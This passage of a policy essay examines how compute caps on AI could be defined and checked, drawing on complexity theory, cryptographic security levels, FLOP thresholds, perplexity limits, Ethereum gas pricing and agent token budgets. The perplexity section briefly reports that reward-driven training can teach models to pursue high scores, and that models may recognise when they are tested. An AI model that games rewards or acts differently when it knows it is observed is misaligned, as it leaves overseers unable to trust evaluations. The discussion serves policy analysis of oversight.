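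For any single input, there is also a machine with the answer built in. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits is about 1.1 × 10^12 bits, so a machine that already contained them could write them out in about 10^12 steps, however long the training took. Nobody could build that machine without doing the training first, but its step count wouldn't include the training.

As for the second premise, a treaty could avoid conversion by allowing training only on listed types of chip. That would work for a few years, but it would ban every new kind of hardware until somebody had rated it, and rating it would mean choosing a conversion.

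The better reply is to replace the thesis with a proven simulation between two particular machines, with a known exponent and constant. This gives a number, but only for the worst case. To check palindromes, a one-tape Turing machine needs the square of the number of steps a two-tape machine needs, but both take n steps to check whether a word of n letters contains a z. A cap that allowed the square for everything would be far too loose for most tasks.

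Ordinary digital chips avoid this problem when they train neural networks. They all have fixed word lengths and built-in multipliers, so the overhead between them is roughly a constant factor. The remaining disagreements are about the size of such factors, and one way to judge them is by how long the growth of training runs would take to cover the gap. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four to five times a year. At fivefold growth:

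| Factor | Where it arises | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | The EU's margin for estimates | 0.2 |
| 2 | Counting a multiply-accumulate as one operation or two | 0.4 |
| 10 | The gap between the EU's threshold and California's | 1.4 |
| 18 | Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters or only the active ones | 1.8 |
| 83 | T log T overhead at 10^25 steps | 2.7 |
| 3 × 10^12 | The square root of 10^25 instead of 10^25 | 18 |
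| 10^25 | The square of 10^25 instead of 10^25 | 36 |

At fourfold annual growth, the factor of 10 equals 1.7 years of growth and the factor of 83 equals 3.2 years. A quadratic overhead is modest by the standards of the thesis, but it produces an error of 18 years, which is too large to defend.

### The linear speed-up theorem

Complexity theory helps even less with constant factors than with exponents. In their 1965 paper, Hartmanis and Stearns also proved the linear speed-up theorem. If a Turing machine with at least two tapes needs T steps for an input of length n, then for any fraction ε, however small, another Turing machine gives the same answers in about εT + n steps.

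The new machine gets its speed from a bigger alphabet. To run ten times as fast, it stores each block of 60 cells as a single symbol. It first copies the input into this form, which accounts for the n steps, and then repeats a cycle of six steps. In the first four, it visits the symbols to the left and right of its head and returns. Its state then records the content of every cell that the old machine's head could reach in its next 60 steps, so it can look up the outcome in its table of rules. The old head can enter only one of the two neighbouring blocks in 60 steps, so the new machine needs only two more steps to write the changes. Each cycle therefore does the work of 60 old steps, or 600 if the blocks have 600 cells.

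Nobody can build such a machine, because its table would be too large. If each cell holds a 0, a 1 or a blank, a block of 60 cells has 3^60 possible contents, and the table needs rules for all of them. That is about 4 × 10^28, more than the number of atoms in a human body. The definition of a Turing machine still allows it, since the table can be any finite size.

Number packing on real chips uses the same trick on a smaller scale, and bit weighting counters the trick in both cases. If a step counts in proportion to the width of the symbol it handles, 60 old steps on single cells count as 60, and six new steps on 60-cell symbols count as 360. Bit weighting is only a partial remedy because it ignores the size of the new machine's transition table. If the old machine spent a billion steps moving back and forth within one block, a suitable table could give the result in one step.

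A step count is therefore definite only once someone has fixed the machine's alphabet and rules. Theorists can leave these open because they study how counts grow, but treaty drafters have to choose a reference machine. For neural networks, this could be a digital machine that multiplies matrices in the ordinary way, with two operations per multiply-accumulate, and skips only the parameters a token doesn't use. The choice is arbitrary, like the length of a metre, but the count is exact once everyone uses the same machine.

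### Where a polynomial is precise enough

Some tasks need so much computation that even a quadratic or cubic error in the cap would not put them within reach. An attacker who tries every key of the standard cipher AES with a 256-bit key has to test up to 2^256 keys, about 1.2 × 10^77. If a cap limited attackers to 10^25 steps, but a quadratic error about the machine raised the real limit to 10^50, they would still fall short by a factor of about 10^27. A cubic error would raise the limit to 10^75, still too low by a factor of more than 100.

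Polynomial differences matter more for the version with 128-bit keys. It has about 3.4 × 10^38 keys, so a limit of 10^25 steps easily protects it, but a limit of 10^50 doesn't protect it at all. Agreement up to a polynomial is precise enough only if the gap between the limit and the number of steps the task takes is larger than the polynomial difference.

Training has no known gap like that between feasible and hopeless runs. A model's prediction error falls gradually as a developer adds compute. Several companies could afford this year the runs that a cap would forbid. Polynomial precision would suffice if dangerous systems needed 10^60 steps, but then a cap would be unnecessary.

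### How cryptographers came to need exact numbers

Cryptographers have already faced this problem. In the older style of proof, a cipher is secure if no polynomial-time attack has more than a negligible chance of success as its keys get longer. That definition doesn't help a bank choose a key length. In the 1990s Mihir Bellare, Phillip Rogaway and others began to prove numerical limits instead, an approach known as concrete security. A typical result, in the style of *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai, Jokipii and Rogaway, 1997), gives a formula for ε, an upper bound on the probability of success for an attacker who runs for at most t steps and sees at most q blocks of data.

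For several common ways of using a cipher, the formula contains a term of about q²/2^(b+1), where q is the number of blocks processed and b is the number of bits in a block. With 64-bit blocks, this term reaches one half after 2^32 blocks, or only 34 GB of data. With 128-bit blocks it takes 2^64 blocks, over four billion times as many. A proof in the older style would give the same result for both ciphers.

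Concrete security needs a reference machine to define the attacker's running time t, and it uses a fixed random-access machine. By convention, t also includes the length of the attacker's program, so that a huge table built into the program counts toward t.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead uses reference tasks. In 2016 it asked cryptographers for encryption and signature methods that could withstand quantum computers. Its *Submission Requirements and Evaluation Criteria* defined five security categories. A method belongs to a category if breaking it takes at least as many resources as a particular attack on an existing standard. For comparison, NIST estimated how many logic gates (elementary operations on single bits) each attack would take on a conventional computer.

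| Category | Reference task | Estimated gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding an AES key of 128 bits | 2^143 |
| 2 | Finding two messages with the same 256-bit fingerprint | 2^146 |
| 3 | Finding an AES key of 192 bits | 2^207 |
| 4 | Finding two messages with the same 384-bit fingerprint | 2^210 |
| 5 | Finding an AES key of 256 bits | 2^272 |

The comparison must hold on every measure of resources that NIST considers relevant in practice. This makes the categories fairly robust to new hardware, since a machine that speeds up both attacks equally doesn't change the comparison. For a cap, inspectors could similarly run a standard training job on an unfamiliar chip and express a developer's chip time as a multiple of that job. This would work best when the developer's run resembled the standard job, because a chip can be very fast at one task and slow at another, as the comparison between an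 A100 and a Chinese chip at reconstructing brain surfaces showed.

Neither a reference machine nor a reference task settles how to count memory. *Non-uniform Cracks in the Concrete* (Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, 2013) criticizes the usual definitions on this point. One of its examples is P-256, a widely used system for digital signatures and key exchange that is supposed to take about 2^128 steps to break. An attacker could first spend about 2^170 steps preparing a table with about 2^85 entries, then use it to break any one key in about 2^85 further steps. The standard definition counts the program's running time and its length, which includes the table, but not the work of finding the program. By that definition the attack takes about 2^86 steps, so P-256 does not meet its supposed level of security.

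Bernstein and Lange stressed that the attack is no threat. They took it as evidence that the definition measures the wrong thing, and one repair they considered was to multiply the attacking machine's chip area by its running time. For one processor with a table of 2^85 entries, running for 2^85 steps, that product is 2^170, far above 2^128. A training cap that counted only the final run would have a similar loophole, because a developer could move work into preparing the data.

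Attacks with equal step counts can also differ greatly once chip area is counted. To find two messages with the same 256-bit fingerprint, an attacker can compute about 2^128 fingerprints on one processor and store them all, or use a method that needs very little memory. Both take about 2^128 steps, but area multiplied by time is about 2^256 for the first and about 2^128 for the second.

The argument resurfaced over Kyber-512, an encryption method NIST had selected for category 1. The best known attacks on it need enormous amounts of memory, and NIST reasoned that accessing that memory made them harder than their gate counts implied. In *The Inability to Count Correctly* (2023), Bernstein objected that NIST had multiplied two amounts of work that it should have added. Suppose each round of an attack takes 2^25 bit operations plus memory access equivalent to 2^35 bit operations. The sum is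 about 2^35 and the product is 2^60, so multiplying overstates the work by a factor of more than 30 million. NIST kept its rating and published the method as a standard in August 2024.

These specialists had an agreed list of reference tasks and were arguing about a single method, yet they still differed by a far larger factor than any in the disputes over FLOP. They can tolerate the difference because a key length can include a generous margin. A regulator can't add a similar margin to a cap without reducing the developer's capacity by the same factor.

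### What an exact count would miss

A reference machine would give every declared training run a definite total of computation. In late 2026, several people with a stake in the answer argued about whether capping that total would still limit what regulators care about.

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders overestimate how much compute the company uses. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less, as IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports. McCandlish gave no accounting method. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), relayed a later clarification that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes.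 It is still unclear how the figure treats number formats, abandoned runs and skipped operations, and a factor of two from any of these could move a model from just under 10^26 FLOP to just over it.

"Most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, guessed that Anthropic's largest models had used more than 10^26 and that several of its Opus models had used less.

If the figure is roughly right, California's definition of a frontier model, which starts at 10^26 operations, leaves out most of a leading developer's models. McCandlish himself said that compute tracks the frontier less closely than people expected, that many recent gains came from better algorithms, and that a 10^26 threshold alone would miss some capable models. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported the California law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.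 McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes its training is more efficient than theirs.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models and would burden smaller developers, who can absorb fixed costs less easily than large ones.

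By Sacks's figure, a threshold of 10^25 is far behind the frontier, while by McCandlish's it is less than a factor of ten below many of the models that matter. Both could be right, since developers differ in efficiency and the largest models may use much more computation than the rest. Almost no outsider can check, because developers usually keep their totals secret. Counting a multiply-accumulate as one operation or two changes a total by at most a factor of two, so that choice would not resolve a disagreement of about a factor of ten or more.

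Sacks's point about small firms is a reason to add a revenue test to a threshold, as the American statutes already do for some duties. It is a weaker objection to a cap, because anyone who stays below the cap only has to prove it.

Anthropic uses the term "compute multipliers" with investors for the efficiency that McCandlish described. Its co-founder Tom Brown explained that a multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026). Successive multipliers compound. A slide from the presentation shows them rising ever faster from July 2024 to October 2026, but it is weak evidence of how fast efficiency is improving because its vertical axis has no numbers, a footnote describes the points as illustrative, and its origin is unconfirmed.

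If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate MIRI's paper cites, even an exactly measured cap would loosen by a factor of 81 in four years. That is about as much as if the cap had never specified a machine and the overhead were T log T. backslashN worries that this loosening undermines agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because dangerous training would eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor.

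Heim and Koessler considered "effective compute", a unit that corrects for this by adjusting the number of operations for improvements in algorithms. They judged it a better proxy for risk than the plain number but much harder to measure. A regulator would have to know a developer's multiplier, which is a trade secret and depends on the task used to measure it. In 2024 they also advised regulators to count only pre-training. Fine-tuning then usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. Yet by the estimates they cite, improvements after pre-training could be worth 5 to 20 times the original compute, so even then a small part of the compute could account for a large part of a model's capability.

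A California state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends a different kind of limit. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates the report to 16 November 2026. According to the Governor of California's announcement of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommended new powers over AI companies include capping the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin describes this as a cap on how much computing power a company can devote to having AI systems do AI research. The recommendations aren't binding, and the legislature would have to pass them.

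Such a cap would need a unit of computation and a way to tell what the computation is for. An AI agent that improves a training program performs the same multiplications as one that repairs a customer's website, so counters on the chips couldn't distinguish them. The regulator would depend on the company's records of which tasks it gave its agents.

### Perplexity as a rival measure

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting a property of the model instead of the computation that went into it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he asked developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

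Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text it hasn't seen. Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The loss for each token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, which gives 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, with an average of 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to that average, here 2.15, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. Pachocki reports the average loss, also called log-perplexity. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further surprises at around 0.68 to 0.70.

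Perplexity has an advantage as a unit for a cap that Pachocki doesn't discuss, which is that it doesn't depend on the machine. Apart from rounding, a model assigns the same probabilities to the same text on an H100, on another company's chip or on a Turing machine, so there are no steps to convert between machines and no polynomial factor to allow for. A better training algorithm doesn't loosen the limit either, since a developer who reaches a loss of 0.70 with a quarter of the compute has still reached 0.70. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, speaking personally, preferred perplexity to compute alone for a similar reason.

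But perplexity depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. If a model's losses over a passage add up to 200, the average is 0.8 when the passage is split into 250 tokens and 1.0 when it is split into 200 longer ones. Averaging over characters would remove this effect, but the result would still depend on the text. OpenAI measured its values on its own internal code. Anthropic published its curve in reply, but Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. A treaty would therefore need a reference text in place of a reference machine. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project think that a third party could put together a shared test set fairly easily.

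Regulators would also lose some advantages of counting operations. A developer can calculate a run's operations before it starts, but can only forecast its loss. The developer would have to check the loss at intervals during training and stop at the limit. An inspector who only watches the chips from outside cannot learn the loss, so verification would require access to the model.

The most serious objection is that pre-training is only part of how developers build a model. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before answering, greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, his published figures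 include four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. An operation count does better in principle, because reinforcement learning uses the same arithmetic on the same chips and can count toward the same total.

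Kaplan adds that a limit that covers only pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score. Anthropic's recent tests found less misaligned behaviour in larger models, with scores falling from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If that pattern is real, the limit would favour the riskier kind of training. Kaplan cautions that the models have become better at recognising when someone is testing them, which could explain part of the improvement.

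Perplexity is also easy to falsify. Larsen and colleagues observe that a model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that. A developer could more subtly mix the model's predictions half and half with random guesses over the whole vocabulary. That nearly halves the probability of most correct tokens and adds up to 0.69 to the loss, enough to make a model with a loss of 0.70 look worse than GPT-3.5. Anyone who knew about the mixing could undo it with a line of code. Auditors would have to read the training program and the data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. It may sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating, for example if a developer has legitimate reasons to train on something other than predicting the next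 token.

Larsen and colleagues also argue that under a perplexity limit, developers would keep improving their algorithms without applying them to bigger or better models. If somebody stole the improvements or broke the agreement, the accumulated gains could arrive all at once. A compute cap has the same problem. Like MIRI, Larsen and colleagues want to limit progress in algorithms as well, in their case for pre-training. They suspect that today's pre-trained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training, in which case a perplexity cap would come too late.

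They still favour Pachocki's proposal, though they think other ways of slowing development would be better. A limit would buy time even if developers later caught up, and companies could close loopholes as they found them. Kaplan would rather combine capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors at the companies, and a delay before developers use a new model internally to build its successor.

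OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the proposal. Pachocki hasn't specified the first limit or when it would take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. His essay also doesn't name anyone to judge whether a developer has crossed it.

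## Caps on running programs: a fixed price for each operation

A training cap has to cover whatever hardware developers choose, so its drafters have to convert between machines. Someone who runs other people's programs can instead define an abstract machine, set a fixed price for each of its instructions, and have every physical computer emulate it. A program's total price is then the same on a laptop as on a server.

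Ethereum does this on a large scale. It is a network of thousands of computers, called nodes, that jointly keep a record of accounts and payments. Users can store small programs on it, called smart contracts, and anyone can pay to run one. Every node that checks the record reruns the program to confirm the result, so a program that looped forever would stall them all. No algorithm can always tell in advance whether a program will stop, so Ethereum charges for each instruction as it runs, in a unit called gas.

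### Gas, instruction by instruction

The abstract machine is the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM). It works on 256-bit whole numbers held in a stack, and each instruction takes its inputs from the stack and puts its result back on it. *Opcodes for the EVM* lists 3 gas for an addition and 5 for a multiplication. Writing a number to permanent storage takes thousands of gas, because every node then has to keep it.

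Perez and Livshits, in *Broken Metre*, a 2020 paper on attacking the gas system, work out the cost of a program that multiplies 2 by 3 and stores the answer. With a limit of 50,000 gas, it would run like this at the prices of the time:

| Step | Effect | Gas | Gas left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the transaction | Fixed charge | 21,000 | 29,000 |
| PUSH1 2 | Puts 2 on the stack | 3 | 28,997 |
| PUSH1 3 | Puts 3 on the stack | 3 | 28,994 |
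| MUL | Replaces both with 6 | 5 | 28,989 |
| PUSH1 5 | Puts the storage address on the stack | 3 | 28,986 |
| SSTORE | Writes 6 at address 5 | 20,000 | 8,986 |

The total is 41,014 gas. The sender pays for that amount in ether, Ethereum's currency, at a price per unit of gas that the sender offers. Demand changes the fee but not the gas count.

If the sender had set the limit at 41,000, the machine would have reached SSTORE with 19,986 gas left, less than the 20,000 SSTORE needs. It would have stopped there and undone the program's changes, and the sender would still have paid for all 41,000. If failed runs were free, an attacker could make the nodes work without pay by always stopping just short of the end.

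The limit guarantees that the program halts. Every instruction uses at least 1 gas, except those that end the program or the part of it that is running. A program with a limit of G gas can therefore execute at most about G instructions, and this bound holds without anyone having to predict what the program will do.

The count is also reproducible. Any node that starts from the same record must get 41,014, because the nodes have to agree on whether a program ran out of gas. If the limit were in seconds, a fast node would finish some programs that a slow one cut off, and their records would diverge.

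Until recently, one Ethereum transaction could use up an entire block, the batch of transactions that nodes process together about every 12 seconds. *EIP-7825*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal by Rebuffo and Wahrstätter (2024), called for a limit of 16,777,216 gas (2^24) per transaction, partly so that no single transaction could delay the network. Ethereum adopted the limit in its Fusaka upgrade in December 2025, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). Nodes reject any transaction that specifies more gas than the limit, even if the block has room for it. *Capping Transaction Gas*, an analysis of 252 million transactions over six months, found that the limit would affect only a few sophisticated users, none of whom would have lost more than 0.27 ether.

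This is a compute cap in the strict sense, though a tiny one by AI standards. The layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has 2^24 matrix entries, so one pass through it would use eight times the limit at 8 gas per multiply-accumulate. A programmer could use less gas by packing several numbers into one word, since MUL uses 5 gas whether it multiplies 2 by 3 or two 128-bit numbers. One 256-bit word can hold at most sixteen products of 8-bit numbers.

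### Operations priced below their real cost

In September 2016 an attacker flooded Ethereum with transactions that used EXTCODESIZE, an instruction that returns the size of another contract's code. Each use cost 20 gas, so about 1,500 uses cost less than a cent, but each one could force a node to search its disk. When Perez and Livshits replayed the malicious transactions, each took about 20 to 80 seconds, while an average transaction takes a few milliseconds. During the attack the network produced blocks at less than half its usual rate.

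A second attack used SELFDESTRUCT, then named SUICIDE, which deletes a contract and sends its money to another account. The instruction was free, and if the receiving account didn't exist, the nodes had to create it. The attacker created accounts until the nodes ran short of memory.

Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin responded with new prices in *EIP-150* (2016). He explained that the attacks exploited instructions that read from disk, and set the prices so that nodes would need to read no more than about 8 MB to process a block.

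| Instruction | What it does | Old price (gas) | New price (gas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXTCODESIZE | Finds the size of a contract's code | 20 | 700 |
| EXTCODECOPY | Copies a contract's code | 20 | 700 |
| BALANCE | Reads an account's balance | 20 | 400 |
| SLOAD | Reads a number from storage | 50 | 200 |
| CALL and two variants | Runs another contract | 40 | 700 |
| SELFDESTRUCT | Deletes a contract | 0 | 5,000, plus 25,000 if it creates an account |

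The price of a multiplication didn't change. Some existing contracts would have stopped working because they assumed a call cost 40 gas when calculating how much to pass to another contract. Buterin therefore also changed the rule for calls that request too much gas. These calls used to fail, but now they receive at most 63/64 of the caller's remaining gas.

Perez and Livshits tested whether the corrected prices matched real costs. They re-ran 2.5 months of Ethereum's history from 2018 on an ordinary cloud server and timed each instruction. Even simple arithmetic was uneven:

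| Instruction | Gas | Average time (billionths of a second) | Gas per microsecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3 | 82 | 37 |
| Multiplication | 5 | 97 | 52 |
| Division | 5 | 476 | 11 |
| Exponentiation | about 51 | 288 | 177 |

A program that only divides gets 17 times as much processor time for the same gas as one that only exponentiates. Across whole transactions after the 2016 change, gas was more closely correlated with the amount of new storage (0.91) than with running time (0.51). Perez and Livshits call running time "completely uncorrelated" with gas, which is too strong for a coefficient of 0.51.

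The time taken to read from disk varied more. Large test contracts ran 24 to 33 times faster when the operating system still had their data in memory from an earlier run. The time an instruction takes can therefore depend heavily on what the node did shortly before, which a fixed price can't reflect.

They then searched for the program that would run longest on a given amount of gas. The search imitated evolution, starting with random programs weighted towards slow instructions. It kept the ones that used the least gas per second, spliced pairs of them together, changed instructions at random, and repeated. An average transaction on their server used about 20 million gas per second. After 243 generations, the programs used 107,000 gas per second, so one block's worth (9.9 million gas) took 93 seconds to run, while new blocks arrived every 13 seconds.

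The slowest programs took almost 190 times as much real time per unit of gas as an average program. Every node would still have counted the same gas and stopped at the same instruction. Perez and Livshits estimated that an attacker could prevent ordinary nodes from keeping up with the network for about 74 cents per block. They reported this to the Ethereum Foundation, which paid them $5,000.

Faster software fixed most of the problem. An improved version of Geth, the most widely used node program, cut the time for 10 million gas of the malicious transactions from 76 seconds to 3. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) attributes the slowness to processor time, but Perez and Livshits found that most of the time went to reading and writing data, with no significant increase in processor use. The survey's recommendation to treat gas prices as estimates that need regular measurement is still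 sound.

### Changing the price list

The price list has to change when operations become slower or faster to run. As Ethereum's stored record grows, finding an entry in it takes longer. The price of SLOAD rose from 50 to 200 gas in 2016 and later to 800, according to the security firm ChainSecurity. Since 2021, under the Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-2929*, the charge has been 2,100 gas for a transaction's first access to a storage address and 100 gas for later ones. The first-access charge also applies to writing, so the small program above now uses 43,114 gas. ChainSecurity also reports a price cut for one cryptographic operation after programmers found faster ways to do it.

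Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, contains the first changes to storage prices since 2021. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) presents them as necessary for raising the network's capacity about threefold. Silva and Dietrichs (2025) keep a list of the planned prices, which aren't final, in *EIP-8007*. Creating a storage entry would cost 97,920 gas instead of 20,000, and creating an account 183,600 instead of 25,000. Both new prices come from charging 1,530 gas per new byte.

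Arithmetic instructions would keep their present price. Earlier drafts had raised the price of some, but developers repeated their tests with software that can process transactions in parallel, and every instruction they examined met the target speed of 100 million gas per second.

As in 2016, programs that assume the old prices may fail. The Ethereum Foundation replayed past transactions under the new prices and found that most contracts would be unaffected and that a higher gas limit would fix most of the rest. Contracts with fixed gas amounts written into them could break permanently. A Foundation developer estimated that around 15,000 contracts were affected, according to CryptoPotato's *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date*. Developers cancelled a test in October over these concerns. They then scheduled one for 15 December 2026 but, as The Block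 reports, set no date for the main network.

A treaty that capped computation with a price list would need a similar process for revising it, and states would have to agree on each revision. Developers would look for underpriced operations. They would also use different hardware, and no single list may be right for all of it. Buterin (2024) observes in *EIP-7667* that Ethereum set its prices for hash functions, which compute short fingerprints of data, according to how long they take on an ordinary processor. Some newer systems produce a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly, so that others needn't run it again. Proving hash functions takes a great deal of computation, so their gas prices are far too low for these systems.

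### One meter or several

Gas adds computation, storage and data transfer into one number, which works well only if programs use them in fairly steady proportions. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (Heimbach and Babel, 2026) tested this by sampling 3,000 blocks a day throughout 2025 on Ethereum and on Base, a cheaper network built on top of it. On Ethereum, writing to storage took 34.9% of the gas that programs used. On Base, the largest reported items were reading from storage, at 29.2%, and computation, at 24.3%. Ethereum's mix also moved towards computation during the year, as the network doubled the gas limit for a block.

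Separate meters would waste less capacity. Suppose the nodes can do 60 million gas of arithmetic in the time available for a block and can also store 60 million gas of new data. With one limit of 60 million, a block split evenly between the two uses half of each capacity. With a separate limit of 60 million for each, a block could use all of both, and a block that contained only arithmetic still couldn't overload the processors.

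Glamsterdam would separate the meters only partly, by counting gas for new storage as "state gas" instead of "execution gas". The limit of 2^24 per transaction would apply only to execution gas. Data transfer would still use execution gas, but the minimum gas for data sent with a transaction would rise from 10 or 40 per byte to 64, which limits the size of a block. According to Silva and Dietrichs, developers declined a proposal to meter each resource separately throughout the machine. A cap with several meters is harder to understand and to comply with, since a program has to stay under every limit at once.

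### Fuel and heartbeats

Gas needs detailed prices because strangers pay to run programs on other people's computers. Otherwise, a cruder meter may be enough. For example, Wasmtime runs programs in WebAssembly, a compact instruction format used in browsers and on servers. It can give a program a supply of "fuel", which the program uses up at roughly one unit per instruction. When the fuel runs out, the operator can end the program, which makes the limit a cap, or pause it and decide whether to let it continue, which makes the limit more like a threshold.

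Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* compares fuel with "epochs", a mechanism that stops programs by the clock. Epochs slow a program down by only about 10%, less than fuel does. But with epochs, the same program with the same input may stop at different places on different runs, or finish on some of them, whereas with fuel it always stops at the same instruction.

This holds only if nothing else differs between the runs. If a program requests more memory, one computer may be able to supply it while another can't, and the program then behaves differently on each. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* therefore recommends setting memory aside before the program starts, as well as using fuel.

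Lean, a proof assistant, is a program that checks mathematical proofs, and it counts "heartbeats". Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, said on Lean's forum that one heartbeat is a thousand small memory allocations, or requests for a small piece of memory (Dorais 2021, *Heartbeats*). Lean makes many of these requests as it builds and rewrites formulas, so the count roughly follows the amount of work.

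Users share proofs, and a proof that passed on a fast computer shouldn't fail on a slow one because it took too long. Counting memory allocations instead of time prevents this, at least if both computers run the same version of Lean. Lean's documentation calls the mechanism a "deterministic timeout" and cautions that the internal count is a thousand times the one users see.

A heartbeat is a poor measure of anything but allocations. De Moura explained that a program that repeatedly takes and releases memory can use many heartbeats but little memory, while one that creates a few huge tables uses few heartbeats but a lot of memory. By the same logic, a loop that allocated nothing would use no heartbeats and could run forever, so heartbeats, unlike gas, don't guarantee that a program halts.

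Lean also resets the count before each command. De Moura confirmed that breaking a long proof into smaller lemmas helps avoid the limit, since each lemma gets its own allowance. In a compute cap, splitting work this way would be a loophole. It can also be unclear which limit applies. In *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases?*, Robert (2025) reports hitting a limit of 200,000 heartbeats after setting the limit to a million in the command and a billion in the file.

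| Meter | What it counts | Same result on every run | Real cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Instructions, weighted by a price list | Yes | Varied almost 190-fold in Perez and Livshits's test |
| Fuel | Instructions, nearly all equal | Yes, if memory and inputs are the same | Varies, since a slow memory access counts the same as an addition |
| Epochs | Elapsed time | No | Equal time, unequal work |
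| Heartbeats | Small memory allocations | Intended to be | Varies with how the program uses memory |

### The step for a language-model agent

An agent is a program that repeatedly sends a language model a record of the task so far and gets back the next action. It carries out the action, often by calling a tool such as a search engine or a command line, and adds the result to the record. Like a smart contract, it may never stop on its own, so operators need a limit, which they could set in tokens, forward passes or FLOP.

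Tokens are the easiest to count, and model providers already bill by them. Anyone who has the transcript and the rule for splitting text into tokens can check the total. Rerunning the agent wouldn't confirm the total, because a model's output is usually partly random. A token limit also stops the agent, provided every turn uses at least one token and every tool call eventually finishes.

But a token is not a fixed amount of computation. Producing one takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, ignoring the part of attention that involves no parameters:

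| Model | Parameters used per token | Operations for a million tokens | Tokens allowed by a cap of 10^17 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 1 billion | 2 × 10^15 | 50 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 7.4 × 10^16 | 1.4 million |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 1.4 × 10^17 | 710,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 8.1 × 10^17 | 120,000 |

The same million-token limit allows the largest of these models 405 times as much computation as the smallest. An operator under a token limit would therefore choose the largest model available, since its tokens are usually the most useful. Under a limit in FLOP, the operator would have to weigh the quality of its tokens against their number.

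The number of operations per token also varies within one model, because later tokens need more attention arithmetic. For a model with a width of 8,192, a token with 131,072 others before it takes about 3.7 times as many operations as the first token. Most agents' records keep growing, so their last steps take the most operations.

A limit must also specify whether text counts again when the agent resends it. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls to the model, and each call adds 2,000 tokens to the record, for a total of 100,000. If the operator keeps the model's intermediate results between calls, the model processes each token once. Otherwise, it processes 2,000 tokens on the first call, 4,000 on the second and so on, for a total of 2.55 million.

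Forward passes are a worse unit. One pass can process a prompt of 100,000 tokens or produce a single new token, and it can serve one user or sixty. Operators can also reduce the number of passes by having a small model predict the next few tokens and the large model check all the predictions at once. If the small model predicts four tokens and the first three are right, one pass yields four usable tokens, the three correct predictions and one from the large model. The large model has done the arithmetic for five tokens, so it uses a quarter as many passes but 25% more operations than if it had generated the four tokens one at a time.

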